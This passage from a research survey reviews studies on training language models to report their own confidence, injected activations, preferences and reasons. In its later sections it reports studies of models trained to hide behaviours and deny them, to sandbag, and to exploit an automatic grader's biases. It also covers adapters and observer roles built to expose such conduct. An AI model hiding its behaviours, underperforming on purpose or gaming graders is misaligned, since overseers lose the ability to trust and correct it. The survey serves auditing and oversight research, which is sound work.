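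The Brier-trained model writes out its reasoning and an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Its report can therefore draw on its own text, and Lindsey's internality criterion excludes reports that do so. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points, compared with 37 points for the model trained only on right answers. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the analysis. But the model still wrote its ordinary reasoning first, so this doesn't show that its confidence came directly from an internal state.

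Later work extends these rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) covers the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on one set of factual questions also improved how models expressed uncertainty on mathematics and on much harder factual questions. It trains models to match their wording to their internal uncertainty, which a model can do while being confidently wrong.

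### When training for reasoning makes self-knowledge worse

Standard reasoning training rewards a right answer equally whether the model knew it or guessed, and does not penalize false confidence, so it could plausibly weaken self-knowledge. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50 after such training on HotpotQA and from 0.56 to 0.47 after training on mathematics. But the model's AUROC was already close to chance before this training, so it had little self-knowledge to lose.

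Stronger evidence comes from Sha and colleagues' finding, discussed earlier, that long reasoning weakens self-assessment. Liu and colleagues report that training smaller models to imitate a larger model's reasoning also weakened self-assessment. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model judged itself best. These experiments used only digit-manipulation tasks, so it is unclear how far the result applies to reasoning in general.

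The survey also cites Cacioli's comparison of the base and assistant versions of a Llama 3 model. The two versions had nearly the same meta-d' and task d', but the assistant version's metacognitive efficiency was slightly lower, mainly on science questions. The evidence suggests that training for capability can harm self-knowledge. The Brier results suggest that the harm comes largely from what the reward omits, since adding a term for honest confidence prevented it.

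### Reading its own knowledge or judging the question

As with confidence trained on a probe, a model can score well on all these measures by learning which kinds of question are hard. Another model could learn this just as well.

Frontier models seem to do much of this before any special training. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". When two models had similar overall accuracy, the difference in their confidence on a question barely predicted which would do better on it. The average judgement of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's factual errors better than its own repeated judgements did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.62).

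Mathematics looked like an exception because reasoning models, when asked only whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting found this by reading the responses. Solving the problem first is a sensible way to give an accurate answer, but it tests the ability to solve the problem more than knowledge of that ability.

Park and colleagues' best evidence that ESMA teaches a model more than which questions are hard comes from a test on invented facts, which no model could have known beforehand. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, which raised its accuracy on such questions from 1.45% to 51.64%. They then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia, without asking the model during this training whether it knew the invented facts. Its d' on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy barely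 changed, at 51.09%.

If the taught half was chosen at random, the wording of a question reveals little about whether the model learned its answer, so another model could not easily have made the same judgements. Some invented facts may still have been easier to guess than others. The gain on that test is also selective. GRPO and PPO could not match it because both erased the new facts before self-knowledge improved.

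A model that reads its own knowledge still needs some internal sign that an answer is right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* examines what that sign might be. Its authors, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared each prediction with the model's actual accuracy and with its consistency, which is how strongly it favoured one option:

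consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy (spread) of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

On arithmetic questions close to the training data, one model's predictions followed its accuracy almost perfectly (r = 0.99). On medical topics it had not been trained on, they followed its consistency (r = 0.94) more closely than its accuracy (r = 0.81), and were far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. Across models, predictions began to track consistency early in training and did so even on new subjects, while they tracked accuracy only later and mostly on questions similar to those in training. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to reading one's own state, and tracking accuracy to what an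 outside observer could learn from a model's track record.

The signal that generalizes is therefore the more introspective of the two, but it misses confident errors, which matter most to a user. A model that firmly believes something false has the same settled internal state as one that firmly believes something true. Training can teach a model to report doubt it already has, but it probably needs better knowledge of an unfamiliar topic to recognize a confident error about it, which would also be a gain in capability.

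## Fine-tuning a model to report changes to its activations

To train a model to recognize its errors, researchers can mark its answers right or wrong. They usually can't check its reports about its internal states this way, but concept injection lets them. Because they add the vector to the model's activations themselves, they know whether a trial contains an injection, which concept the vector represents, how strong it is, and which layer and tokens it affects. Every trial therefore has a known correct answer, and a computer can easily generate thousands of trials.

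The concept's name is the least certain of these labels. A vector for "car" comes from a particular set of weights, so it may stop representing cars as fine-tuning changes them. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman therefore recomputed their vectors every 50 training steps in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*.

### Training on concept vectors

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained a LoRA adapter on DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, using 40 concepts. In half of the examples, Rivera added a concept vector at the last token of the prompt and trained the model to report an injected thought and name it. In the other half, Rivera added no vector and trained the model to report that there was no injection.

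Before training, the model reported an injection on 3 of 240 injected trials and 4 of 60 sham trials, in which no concept was injected. After training, it detected 95% of injections of 20 concepts not used in training. It named the concept 85% of the time at the weakest strength but only 55% at the strongest, where it often repeated itself. It gave no false alarms in the 60 sham trials, but these were nearly the same trial repeated, so they are weaker evidence about false alarms than 60 different situations would be.

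The correct answer was "yes" for every disturbed example, so a model trained this way might learn only to say "yes" to any disturbance. Rivera and David Africa therefore used a harder mix of trials when they extended the experiment to seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Trial | Share | What the researchers do | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 50% | Add a concept vector | Names the concept |
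| Mismatch | 25% | Add one concept but mention another in the prompt | Names the added concept and rejects the other |
| Noise | 12.5% | Add a random vector of the same length | Reports no injection |
| Clean | 12.5% | Add nothing | Reports no injection |

The mismatch trials stop the model from copying the concept out of the prompt. The training covered 500 concepts at six strengths and included an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

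The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections of 121 new concepts and named 71.2% correctly. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on trials without an injection, but with 125 such trials per model, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. Llama 3 8B, trained with the same recipe, detected only 43% of injections, and Rivera and Africa do not know why.

### Turning different vectors toward one direction

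To see how the trained model does this, Rivera and Africa ran Gemma 2 9B with and without an injected concept vector and compared its activations at each layer after the injection. The difference starts as the concept vector itself. Over the following layers, it rotates to roughly the same direction regardless of the concept, and this direction makes the model say that it detects something.

A single formula describes most of this change:

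Δ ≈ Av + b

Here v is the injected vector, Δ is the difference it makes in the last layer, and A and b are a matrix and a vector fitted to 140 training concepts. On new concepts, the predicted and actual differences had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.44 when the prediction assumed that the vector only grew or shrank. For "anger", the raw vector barely affected the scores for "Yes" and "No", but the transformed vector strongly favoured "Yes".

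The original model transforms injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but towards a different direction. When the researchers added the difference predicted for the original model to the trained model, the trained model did not report an injection. They infer that training redirected a path that already existed. This fits earlier evidence that models without special training retain much of the information about an injection.

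They did not find a small set of attention heads responsible for detection. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, and they could eliminate detection only by holding attention at its clean values in every layer from 29 to 41. This does not contradict Zou and colleagues, whose 32 gate heads were spread over several layers of models without this fine-tuning.

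### Which vectors the trained model misses

The trained models detected only vectors that resembled those used in training. Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors in ten ways and scaled them to the same length. Detection rose with a vector's cosine similarity to the training vectors (r > 0.9). Vectors from methods that gave similar directions, such as taking the weights of a linear classifier, were detected at least 67% of the time. Principal components, which were nearly perpendicular to the training vectors, were almost never detected.

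Signal detection theory predicts some of this. Suppose activations vary normally around an expected value, with a covariance matrix Σ that records how much they vary in each direction. The best possible detector for a known vector v added at strength α then has a sensitivity of

d' = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The model is more sensitive to stronger changes, and most sensitive to changes along directions in which activations normally vary little. Activations vary a lot along principal components, so changes along them should be hard to detect. Principal components may also not represent the concept, in which case the model was right not to report it.

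Rivera and Africa's results on strength match this theory only roughly, although the paper treats them as confirmation because detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. A detector of this kind that caught 56% and 94% at the two higher strengths would catch about 29% at 0.5 and give false alarms on about 11% of clean trials. The trained model did neither, so its response must rise more sharply with strength than the theory allows.

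The noise trials probably contributed to the misses as well. They teach the model to answer "no" when a researcher has changed its activations in a direction that doesn't resemble a concept, although "yes" would be the accurate report of any change. The model has therefore learned to recognize concept vectors rather than to report changes in general. Training can also teach a model to report changes that represent no concept, as it did with Ferrara's fine-tuned copy of Qwen.

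### The cost to knowledge and mathematics

The adapter badly damaged Gemma 2 9B's ordinary abilities, even though ordinary examples made up half of the training data. The model's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

Rivera and Africa then weakened the adapter by multiplying its weights by a number s, so that the model used W + sBA instead of W + BA.

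| Adapter scale s | Injections detected | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | About 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 1 (full adapter) | About 91% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

Scaling the adapter to 0.7 lowered detection by about 14 points but recovered 70% of the loss on MMLU and 77% of the loss on GSM8K. This is a much better balance than the full adapter achieved, but the model still lost 16 points in mathematics, so the result is a trade-off in the sense defined earlier rather than a selective gain.

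Some of the drop on GSM8K may come from a change of style, because the test requires a model to write out its working and the detection examples teach it to reply in one short sentence. But MMLU requires only the letter of an option, and the 23-point drop there is too large for style to explain. Rivera and Africa suggest that the adapter has to change the layers after the injection, which also carry information the model needs for other tasks. Training the models to detect steering did not help them resist it, and it weakened their refusals of harmful requests.

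Switching the adapter on only for reports would avoid this drawback, but it might lower the model's detection rate. The model would be reporting on activations it had computed without the adapter, whereas the adapter was on throughout training.

### Introspection fine-tuning

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trains models on a narrower task, sentence localization, and did much less damage. Hahami and colleagues used ten neutral sentences in each example. They supplied the start of the reply, which said that the model detected an injected thought in a sentence, and trained only the number that came next. The loss was

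loss = −log p(i | prompt)

where i is the number of the altered sentence. A model that gives each of the ten numbers the same probability has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives the right number a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51. Every training example contained an injection, so the model had no chance to learn when to say that nothing had happened. The method therefore trains a model to locate injections, not to detect them.

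In one version, the researchers always added the vector at layer 3. In another, they chose the layer at random from six layers between 0 and 15. The table gives results for training on concept vectors, averaged over all the layers and strengths they tested.

| Model and training | Localization (chance 10%) | Strength comparison (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, untrained | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-1B, fixed layer | 28.2% | 35.4% |
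| Llama-1B, random layers | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3B, untrained | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3B, fixed layer | 22.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3B, random layers | 34.7% | 42.5% |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| Llama-8B, fixed layer | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| Llama-8B, random layers | 28.3% | 48.1% |

Training on random layers gave the best localization in all three models. Hahami and colleagues conclude that varying the layer forces a model to learn a strategy that works at any depth. At least part of the advantage has a simpler explanation, because the test also used many layers and random-layer training resembled it more closely. The match between training and test layers may also help explain why the larger models gained less. Training covered all 16 layers of Llama-1B, but the 3B and 8B models have 28 and 32, and their tests included layers deeper than any used in training.

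The 1B model's average of 60.6% probably understates what it learned. A vector added to an earlier sentence after the last layer's attention step cannot affect the answer, so if the tests included that layer, as the training did, no model could beat chance there. Training raised the 1B model's score at its best setting from 15.4% to 100%. The 3B and 8B models already scored 100% at their best settings before training, so training only widened the range of settings at which they succeeded.

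Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the 1B model's localization only to 14.9%. Since Hahami and colleagues tested their models on concept vectors, the low score more likely means that practice with noise carries over poorly to concepts than that models cannot notice noise. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can detect and locate noise, and can to some degree tell it apart from dropout, which sets some activations to zero. Hahami and colleagues' results for the 8B model trained on random vectors are unusable, because the main results give exactly the untrained model's scores while the appendix lists 10% on both tasks.

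Fine-tuning reduced the models' capabilities only slightly. With random layers and concept vectors, the 1B model's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, while its score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, rose from 60.4% to 60.6%. The 8B model lost 1.9 points on MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so drops of this size are probably real if the researchers used all of them.

Performance may have dropped less partly because this training was much lighter. It updated the adapter about 375 times and trained on a single number in each reply, while Rivera and Africa made several thousand updates and trained on whole replies. But Hahami and colleagues did not test mathematics, where Gemma's performance dropped the most, so the comparison is incomplete.

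### Does localization training teach strength comparison?

Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to strength comparison, a task the models had not practised. Their main evidence is that Llama-1B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they take as a sign that the model learned a general way of reading changes to its activations. Chance is 50%, so on average the trained model did about as well as guessing. The 52.2% comes from a separate version of the training that also taught the model to name the concept. The model with the best localization scored 47.8% on strength comparison.

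Because the test swaps the strengths, a model that ignored the injections would choose the same sentence both times and score exactly 50%. The untrained model scored 30.2%. If it always chose one of the two sentences, the injections were already influencing its answers, mostly towards the weaker injection, and reversing every answer would have given 69.8%. The rise from 30.2% to 52.2% is therefore a change in how the model responded to the injections, not evidence that more information about their strength reached the answer.

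The best settings provide better evidence of transfer. Before training, the 1B model scored no higher than 49.9% at any setting, but afterwards it scored 100% at its best setting. Luck can't explain a perfect score over hundreds of comparisons. But the average was only 52.2%, so the other settings must together have averaged below 50%. The model learned to identify the stronger injection at some layers and strengths, but at others it did no better than chance or still tended to choose the weaker one. A user who doesn't know the layer and strength in advance could not rely on its answer.

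After the same training, the larger models scored below chance on average at strength comparison. The 8B model did better on this task when trained at a fixed layer (52.6%) than at random layers (48.1%), but worse at localization. If both tasks drew on one general skill, the version that was better at one should usually have been better at the other.

### Detecting an injection without being able to describe it

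Thompson and colleagues examined whether learning detection transfers to other tasks. They trained two adapters on Gemma 3 27B, one only to say whether there was an injection and the other to name the concept as well. They used 300 nouns for training and 50 for testing, at a strength of 1, and added the vector only to the prompt so that it could not directly steer the words of the reply.

Both adapters detected 100% of injections with no false alarms. The original model, when prompted to answer concisely, had reported an injection on 37.2% of injected trials and 75.4% of clean ones. Macar and colleagues studied the same model and found no false alarms with their prompts, so its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the prompt.

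The adapter trained to name concepts correctly identified 84.6% of them, while the one trained only on detection identified 2.6% and the original model 0%. A model can therefore detect every injection without being able to identify the injected concept.

Thompson and colleagues then asked about properties of the injected concept, such as whether it was living or non-living, and told the model not to name it. The original model called everything living, including concrete and spears. The adapter trained on detection did the same, and the one trained on naming answered "Popes" when the concept was popes. Each question was tested with only six concepts, so a modest improvement could have been missed, but there was no sign of one. Neither adapter significantly improved the model's ability to think about a concept on request while copying an unrelated sentence.

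They also looked for a bias towards "yes". With small adapters, an injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" incorrectly to unrelated questions, including factual ones. The largest adapter, of rank 64, was the least biased and detected injections just as well. They checked for lost capability with only 35 questions from a harder version of MMLU. The result is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, so it could not rule out a serious loss.

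### From injected states to natural ones

Of the results in these experiments, the one for Llama-1B comes closest to a selective gain in reporting injections. Localization rose by 51 points on average, while the score on one test of ability fell by 2.4 points and the score on another did not fall.

A model that can locate an artificial disturbance may still be unable to report the states that arise as it works. Rubin and colleagues showed that even a simple probe can locate the disturbance, so training may only have to connect the trace it leaves to the model's answer. The model might then be no more able to report the rest of its computation than before. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a similar objection to fine-tuning in general, that it may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. The original and trained models handle injected vectors similarly, which counts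 against an entirely new mechanism, but the poor transfer suggests that the ability is narrow.

The mismatch trials may even discourage the model from reporting its natural states. When a prompt mentions joy, the model represents joy as it reads. If the researcher has injected fear, the correct reply in training is that the model detects fear and not joy. The model therefore learns to report the injected concept and leave out the one that came from the text. This is useful for detecting tampering, but someone who wants to know what a model is thinking about usually wants to hear about both.

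Natural states also rarely resemble the training examples. They need not point in the direction of a noun's vector, and they are usually spread over many tokens and layers. Detection fell sharply for unfamiliar directions in Rivera and Africa's tests, so a trained model would probably miss many natural states. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether their training helps a model notice faulty reasoning or an internal conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt. A general ability to read its own activations should also help a model recognize some of its errors, so a direct test would be to train it on injections and then measure its type-2 AUROC on recorded answers to ordinary questions.

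Models can also be trained to explain ordinary processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to predict three aspects of a target model's internal procedures, using labels from experiments on the target. After the same kind of training, models explained themselves more accurately than other models explained them, which skill at reading text alone would not predict. But the target stayed fixed while the explainer's weights changed, so the trained model was describing its original version. Explaining ordinary processing is closer to natural self-knowledge than detecting an injected vector, but this result doesn't show that a model can report on its own activations as it answers.

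## Training a model to describe its own preferences and reasons

To check what a model says about its own preferences and reasons, researchers need to know what those preferences and reasons are. They have either trained a known preference into a model or edited prompts to find out which details change its behaviour. They can then use this knowledge to train the model to describe its preferences and reasons accurately.

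### Stating hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the character took the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

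Here each x is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is a hidden weight between −100 and +100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

Plunkett and colleagues used a fresh set of choices to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. The estimates matched the hidden weights well (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights. They then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the ones the models used.

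| Preferences | Model | Before any training | After training on choices | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Trained in | GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | Not given | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o-mini | Not given | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The lower rows come from 100 new characters, for whom the models had to supply preferences from general knowledge. This transfer is the more useful result, because a developer already knows any weights it has trained in. It is also easier to explain without introspection. A model can base both its choices and its reports on the assumption that most people like high ceilings. Another model could use the same assumption to describe the first model's choices, but Plunkett and colleagues did not test this.

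Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the scale. A model whose choices favor low prices might report a weight of 80 for price when the right answer is −80, and a few dozen examples could correct that. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all, since training on choices may just have taught them to give matching reports. The researchers did not test the models' other abilities or report whether the choices followed the hidden weights as closely after the training on reports as before it.

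### Accurate reports without training on reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) give the best evidence that choices and reports can improve separately. They repeated the choice training on open Qwen3 models with LoRA adapters, without training the models on reports. In an early snapshot of Qwen3-32B, the choices matched the hidden weights at 0.82, but the reports matched the choices at 0.25. In a later snapshot, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

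Noise in the early choices can't explain the 0.25, since a report that gave the hidden weights exactly would have matched those choices at 0.82. The choices also improved, so strictly speaking this is a joint gain, though a very uneven one. Atkinson and colleagues measured only the choice task, so the adapter could have damaged other abilities.

Every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, scoring about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the reports ended up correlating negatively with the choices, and nobody knows why. Atkinson and colleagues picked the settings for the 32-billion-parameter run from 15 random combinations, partly based on how accurate the reports were.

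Gemma 4 31B did not show the same delay. In some runs its reports became accurate as its choices improved, and in others they stayed poor no matter how well it chose.

When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This suggests that the early snapshot had the information but could not state it directly. It may have worked out its weights by considering imaginary choices in its written reasoning.

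### Where the preference is stored

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal report to use it. A preference stored in later layers could still determine which of two options the model chooses.

They switched off the adapter layer by layer, from either end of the network, and recorded when the model's choices and reports stopped following the hidden weights. This happened five or six layers (out of 64) earlier in the later snapshot than in the first. That fits the explanation, but the two snapshots also differ in other ways.

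Atkinson and colleagues ran a more direct test by restricting which layers of Qwen3-14B could learn the preference. The model's reports were inaccurate when they trained an adapter on all 40 layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Its choices still matched the hidden weights at 0.75 or better, though this may be somewhat worse than with the full adapter. Training only the later layers left the reports uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the choices, so the smaller size of the adapter does not explain the improvement.

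This is strong evidence that the location of a weight change affects whether a model can report what it has learned. It doesn't explain why preferences moved to earlier layers in Qwen3-32B without any such restriction.

Training on behaviour can also affect reports through simple association. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words, after which it could say what its first or second word would be. The model may have learned to associate each question with a word, and then produced that word whatever it was asked about the question. The test also allowed only the 50 possible words as answers. Association is a weaker explanation for Macbeth's condos, because the training answers there were only "A" or "B" and the reports were lists of numbers.

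### Testing a report without reading it

If a model's choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. They added one adapter in each pair to the early snapshot of Qwen3-32B and the other to the later one, with both snapshots frozen. All 64 models chose well, but the match between their reports and choices was below 0.3 with the early snapshot and above 0.9 with the later one.

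Atkinson and colleagues then turned each adapter up gradually from zero to full strength. They estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's choices (a list of numbers, a) and to the change in its reported weights (a list, b). The attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

attribution similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the same parts of the model matter in the same proportions for reports and choices, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reports but layer 49 mattered most for choices.

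These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full adapter's effect.

This test is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know whether a report is true, or even to understand it. But the scores vary too much to judge a single model by them. If they follow normal distributions with the published spreads, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. A low score is also weak evidence against a report, because the report may be correct through a causal bypass.

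A more serious problem is that all 32 accurate reporters come from one snapshot and all 32 inaccurate ones from another, so the difference in scores may partly reflect something else that changed between the snapshots. A comparison of 100 characters within the early snapshot avoids this problem. It found a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and accuracy, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38, which means similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

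### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, wanted a single adapter that would make many different models describe what they had learned. They built 682 fine-tuned models with known behaviours, such as adding errors when a user asks for spelling corrections. Most of the main experiments started from Llama 3.3 70B. When such a model describes itself, its weights are

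W + Δᵢ + A

where W is the original model, Δᵢ is the frozen change that created behaviour i, and A is the shared adapter. Only A changes during training. Because A is the same for every model, it can't by itself indicate which behaviour a particular model has, so that information has to come from Δᵢ. A further round of preference training favoured accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. An AI agent that investigated these models with the adapter's help identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method. Another model had learned to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It reported 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never mentioned that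 the aim of these behaviours was to please the grader.

Most of these scores reward hits without penalizing false alarms. The AuditBench agent, for instance, had ten guesses per model. Shenoy and colleagues say that false alarms are common and that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them. In one test, 33.0% of the reports from two models trained to hide their abilities described such behaviour, as did 15.8% of the reports from AuditBench models that were not hiding any, which gives a d' of only 0.56.

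Removing the adapter after the report leaves ordinary behaviour unaffected, but the main results do not include tests of ability with it attached.

In Qwen3-14B, a very small adapter (rank 1, on a single layer) did 69% as well as a full one. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the models could already access the information and needed only a little help to express it. They do not claim this is introspection in the strict sense, which would require a model to know things about itself that others could not learn from the same data.

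Developers would also want to know about behaviours a model had before anyone built an adapter for it. Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on two behaviours. It described them in 22% and 26% of reports when they were added to the model after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them.

### Explanations that follow current behaviour

The labels used to train self-explanations describe the model as it was before training. If its behaviour changes during training, the model may learn to describe how it used to behave.

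Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this in Qwen3-8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. They found the correct reply by running the original model both ways, and trained on

loss = −log p(explanation | question) + λ · KL(original, trained)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's probabilities on ordinary answers differ from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

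With this penalty, about 80% of the model's pairs of answers, one with the hint and one without, stayed the same. On held-out questions, its explanations matched the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time and its own current behaviour 88% of the time, although no label described the current behaviour. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it in models trained on about 22,500 Reddit stories about moral conflicts (82%) and about 23,000 requests that a model might refuse (63%). Without the penalty, behaviour changed much more and the explanations matched the original model better.

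To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the trained model. The copy was right only 78.5% of the time, so the trained model had an advantage in explaining itself.

Its explanations seem to reuse the computation that produces its answers. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another, the changes that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation (r = 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. This is good evidence that the explanations are grounded in that computation, but they cover little of it. A model can predict a hint's effect by working out what it would answer without the hint, and still be unable to say why the hint influenced it.

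The ability also extended to new behaviour. While training the model on hints, Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations. The model then explained its behaviour with 90.5% accuracy on those questions and 79.8% on new nonsense questions.

It is less clear when coupling occurs. In one experiment it disappeared once fewer than about 70% of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. In another, all the training labels came from Llama and agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Coupling persisted, although accuracy fell to 69%. The rate of agreement therefore can't fully explain when coupling occurs, and Guo and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They also trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and measured whether its answers stayed the same rather than whether they stayed as accurate.

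### Questions about real behaviour

Planted hints are convenient, but most of a model's behaviour has causes that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic way to find such causes. An AI investigator reads a model's replies to real users' prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

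Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 37,000 to 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer.

| Model | Hint | Training | "Yes" when it would | "Yes" when it would not |
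|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | Before | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | After | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested MMLU answer | Before | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested MMLU answer | After | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | Before | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | After | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested MMLU answer | Before | 19% | 1% |
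| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested MMLU answer | After | 45% | 1% |

The small model's d' rose from 0 to about 2.3 for opinions and 0.9 for suggested answers. The large model rarely raised a false alarm but still missed most of the hints that mattered. Both models also improved substantially on new investigations of real behaviour, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

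However, these improvements don't seem to depend on a model's access to itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The reverse was also true. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, but in a task that used planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when questions are more varied, such an advantage may need more training data to appear.

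They also tried a KL penalty on ordinary conversation. The penalty kept Qwen3-8B's behaviour almost unchanged and preserved its ability to reason in writing, which training without the penalty had damaged, but it did not improve the predictions.

Asking for a full explanation worked less well than asking for a yes or no. After training on the investigators' explanations, the large model became better at recognizing when a hint had affected its answer (from 59% to 68%), but the small one did not improve. On real behaviour, the explanations produced after training were confident and specific but often wrong, so they misled stronger models, although they helped weaker ones predict the effects of edits.

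### A separate role for self-reports

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to improving introspective accuracy alone. It describes adding an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about what the assistant will do or has done. The observer shares the assistant's weights and was trained on about 45,000 questions, with answers based on the assistant's sampled replies. Additional training kept the assistant's ordinary replies close to those of the original model.

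On five held-out tests, such as whether the assistant had lied or had given in to a user's opinion, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Asking the original assistant directly gave 0.776. When the model could reason before answering, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, went from 86.0% to 86.2%, and its score on GPQA went from 87.4% to 85.9%. Without reasoning, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 66.8% to 64.1%, while its GPQA score rose from 77.3% to 82.8%. Overall ability changed little, although the drop on MMLU-Pro without reasoning may be more than noise.

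The observer scored 0.907 on the original assistant's conversations. On new conversations with the trained assistant, the observer scored 0.899, and the trained assistant now scored 0.892 when asked directly. The new conversations may have been slightly easier to judge, since GLM-5.3, an outside model, also improved on them, but only from 0.828 to 0.848.

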